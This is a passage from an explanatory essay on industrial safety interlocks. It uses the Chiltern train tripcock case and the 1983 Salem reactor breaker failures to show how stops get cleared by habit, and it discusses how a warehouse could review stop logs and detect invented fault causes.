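At 10 miles per hour, a train covers about 800 metres in three minutes. At Chalfont & Latimer, the Chiltern train had stopped 530 metres before the junction. With the three-minute limit, it would have taken about two minutes to get there and would still have been travelling at 10 miles per hour. It actually arrived in less than a minute and was travelling at about 25 miles per hour on the points just beyond. Stopping from 10 miles per hour takes roughly a sixth of the distance needed from 25. The limit would not have prevented the driver's mistake, but it would have given him and the signaller another minute to notice it.

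The train did not have the system. It was one of Chiltern's class 165 trains, which the company refurbished between 2003 and 2005. A 2002 letter suggests that Chiltern and London Underground thought SCAT unnecessary on these trains because the rules forbade Chiltern's drivers to pass a red signal without authority. That reasoning does not hold for a driver who, like the one in 2020, does not know he has passed a red signal.

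Chiltern's newer class 168 trains did have SCAT, but with a limit of 10 seconds, or about 45 metres of travel. The limit had been shortened to reduce delays from false tripcock stops on national lines. This change made the safeguard almost useless on these trains, even if drivers did not ignore it. London Underground told RAIB it had been unaware of the change.

#### The cost of refitting Chiltern's trains

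RAIB recommended that the two companies review their equipment. According to Stewart (2025) in *RAIB Report*, both preferred to replace the tripcocks with TPWS, but the track equipment alone would cost at least £10 million, and the government had not funded the replacement. A cheaper option was to keep the tripcocks, add the three-minute speed limit, and fit a switch to turn the tripcock off on national lines. The switch would have prevented the false stops there, but a driver who forgot to turn the tripcock back on would have lost its protection.

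Chiltern decided against this option as well. It expected to replace the class 165 trains within five years and considered it disproportionate to modify them for so short a time. The regulator accepted this and closed the recommendation in February 2025.

The argument is reasonable if the new trains arrive on time. But in April 2021 Chiltern concluded that it needed to do nothing more if TPWS replaced the tripcocks within five years, but should otherwise fit the speed limit. Almost four years later, TPWS still had no funding, and the company was again relying on a change within five years. Repeatedly relying on such forecasts could leave the trains without the speed limit for about a decade after the near miss.

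A speed limit would also suit a warehouse truck. Three minutes might be too short, though, because a truck with a crooked scanner could go that long without coming near anyone. The limit would protect people better if it lasted until the scanner had detected a test object at a known position.

### Two failures at Salem

A nuclear reactor can stop safely and still be unfit to restart. At Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, the mechanism holding up the control rods got its power through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the rods dropped into the core and shut the reactor down, a safety stop known as a trip.

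The automatic trip signal opened each breaker through an undervoltage attachment, a latch that should release when its coil loses power. The manual switch used the same latch, but it also powered a "shunt" coil that could open the breaker by itself.

#### 22 February 1983

During a start-up, with the reactor at 20% power, the plant lost part of its electrical supply while switching from one source to another. Many alarms sounded, and the operators lost some of their equipment and indicators. The water level in the steam generators was falling fast. After 20 to 30 seconds the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back before he could trip the reactor.

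By coincidence, the automatic system signaled a trip at almost the same moment, but both breakers stayed closed. The manual trip worked about three seconds later, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analysis *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

Staff then investigated why the operators had needed to trip the reactor. They did not notice that the automatic trip had failed, although a computer printout had recorded the sequence of events. The plant reviewed every trip but had no formal procedure for doing so, and it restarted the reactor.

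#### 25 February 1983

Three days later, during another start-up, the reactor was at 12% power when a low water level again triggered the automatic trip. Both breakers again failed to open, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later.

*Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983) explains that the control room display had clearly shown that the system was ordering a trip, but the operators neither understood nor trusted it. They had some reason for doubt, since later tests showed that a very brief signal could light the alarm panel without lasting long enough to trip the reactor. The operators acted on their own reading of the plant's condition and took about 30 minutes to realise that the protection system had failed.

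NRC inspectors arrived the next day. The company discovered the first failure only after their questions led it to reread the printout from 22 February.

Neither event damaged the reactor. The NRC later estimated a 0.23% chance (about 1 in 430) that each could have led to core damage. The estimate is rough because the analysts used a model not adapted to low power and assumed that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten.

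#### The warnings before February

Inspectors found that the latches had been sticking. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the sticking to excessive wear from improper maintenance. According to Dircks, nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers since they were installed, and dirt and poor lubrication probably contributed.

The plant had already had two warnings from its other reactor, Unit 2. One breaker there failed a test in August 1982, and another failed to open during a real trip on 6 January 1983. Technicians then cleaned and lubricated the latches on Unit 1 as well, but the work orders described the job as unrelated to safety, so it received no quality review. Both Unit 1 breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they failed together. One successful operation was poor evidence that the repair had worked, as were the tests after each reset on the AirAsia aircraft.

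Salem's staff looked for a cause before they restarted the reactor on 22 February, so they were not clearing the fault by habit. But they asked only why the reactor had needed to stop, not whether the protective system had stopped it. The second question was easy to miss because the reactor had shut down. The same can happen when a truck halts just short of a worker. Finding the worker in the aisle explains the stop, but the inspector should also check whether the truck began to brake when it should have.

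### The post-trip review

In July 1983, the NRC sent Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, to the companies that ran or were building American reactors. The NRC asked for procedures to ensure that, before restarting a reactor after an unplanned shutdown, staff fully understood what had caused the shutdown and how the safety equipment had responded. It also asked for better maintenance and testing, and for the automatic signal to operate the shunt coil on reactors of Salem's type.

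The NRC then judged each plant's procedure against a set of guidelines. In NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*, they work as follows:

1. A review team determines the root cause of the trip and the sequence of events.
2. The plant corrects the cause.
3. The team checks that the main safety systems responded within their limits. It compares the records with the plant's safety analysis and, where possible, with similar earlier events.
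4. The team looks for wider problems, such as a cause that occurs much more often than expected.
5. If the plant fails to meet any of these conditions, an independent group assesses the event before the restart.

Two people must agree before the reactor restarts after a trip. One is the team leader, a shift supervisor or someone more senior, with experience as a licensed senior operator. The other is an engineer trained in how a reactor behaves during a disturbance. If either refuses, the reactor stays shut down until a review committee has considered the trip. The plant must also preserve the physical evidence so that someone else can check the team's conclusion.

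Under Salem's procedure, the operations manager can authorise a restart after a trip if the cause is clear and all the equipment worked. Otherwise the review committee examines the investigation, and the general manager decides. Dircks reports that the NRC's staff doubted whether operators could interpret the computer printouts even after extra training, so the company agreed that an instrumentation supervisor would read every printout before a restart. On 22 February, nobody who could interpret the available information had been required to look at it.

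The NRC evaluation covers the written procedure, not whether plants later missed fewer failures. In a letter to the government's budget office, the NRC estimated that all the requirements of Generic Letter 83-28 would take companies 50,233 hours a year, roughly the working time of 28 people. That was a manageable amount of work for an industry in which each unplanned shutdown is expensive and a serious accident would be far more so.

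A warehouse with 200 stops a month could not review them all in this way, but it could review the few most serious. If five stops involved a possible collision or had no known cause, and two people spent two hours on each, the reviews would take 20 hours of work a month.

### Finding habitual clearing in the logs

A company can use its records of stops and resets to look for signs that workers aren't inspecting machines, but each sign could also have an innocent explanation.

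| Measure | Sign of habitual clearing | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time from stop to reset | Too short for an inspection | The worker saw what caused the stop |
| Repeats of one fault code | The code soon returns after each reset | The fault is intermittent, and a careful inspection missed it |
| Share of resets with a recorded cause | Many blank or identical entries | One cause really is common |
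| Response to planted test faults | Workers release the machine | The fault was too hard to see |

Reset times can set an upper limit on the share of stops that workers inspect. If an inspection takes five minutes and workers cleared 150 of 200 stops in less than one minute, they cannot have inspected more than 50, or 25%. A long reset time is much weaker evidence that a worker did inspect the machine, because the worker may have been at lunch.

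Repeated fault codes show where resets are not solving the problem. The company should count them by machine, by place and by type of part. Counting by machine alone would have missed the connection at Salem, where the early warnings came from the other reactor.

Planted faults directly test whether workers catch faults, but a company needs many of them. Workers in the earlier example caught 5 of 50, so their true success rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 10% to 20%, a company would need about 200 planted faults before the change and 200 after it. A single warehouse would take a long time to collect these results, so a company with several sites should pool them. The company must also make sure that a truck with a planted fault cannot drive away when someone releases it.

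The railway's experience suggests that routine checks of the records change behaviour. The operator that read its trains' data every day first found that drivers were not reporting a significant number of TPWS and AWS stops. According to the Train Protection Strategy Group, unreported stops then fell practically to zero. The operator also graded each stop for risk on a four-level scale, and did not automatically discipline drivers for errors. The fall shows that drivers reported more stops, but it doesn't show whether they diagnosed them any better.

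### When people game the measures

Train drivers had reasons to hide a TPWS stop, including time pressure and fear of discipline. Some reported it as a late response to an AWS warning, which sounds less serious. Others believed that was what had happened, because the old panel shows both in the same way. The train's data recorder can show which one occurred, but a truck's log often cannot show whether a worker looked behind a pallet.

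Workers can satisfy most measures without inspecting anything. If managers question every reset made within a minute, workers can wait a minute before pressing the button. If they must enter a cause, they can copy the last one. Suppose workers enter a cause for all 200 resets in a month and choose "dirty scanner" for 150 of them. At a random 30 of those 150 stops, a technician checks the truck before anyone cleans or releases it, and finds a dirty scanner only 6 times. About 80% of the "dirty scanner" entries are then probably wrong, even though every reset has a recorded cause.

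Spot checks like the technician's are the best defence against invented causes, because workers cannot predict which entries someone will verify. The company can also ask for evidence that is easy to provide after a real inspection, such as a photograph of the obstruction. It should avoid paying bonuses for quick resets or complete records, since either bonus gives workers a reason to invent a cause.

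Workers also need to be able to enter "cause not found" without being punished for it. Under the sorting rule, that answer sends the truck to a specialist, and the worker may miss her target during the wait, while choosing "dirty scanner" gets the truck moving in seconds. A spare truck to take over the load would make it much easier to answer honestly.
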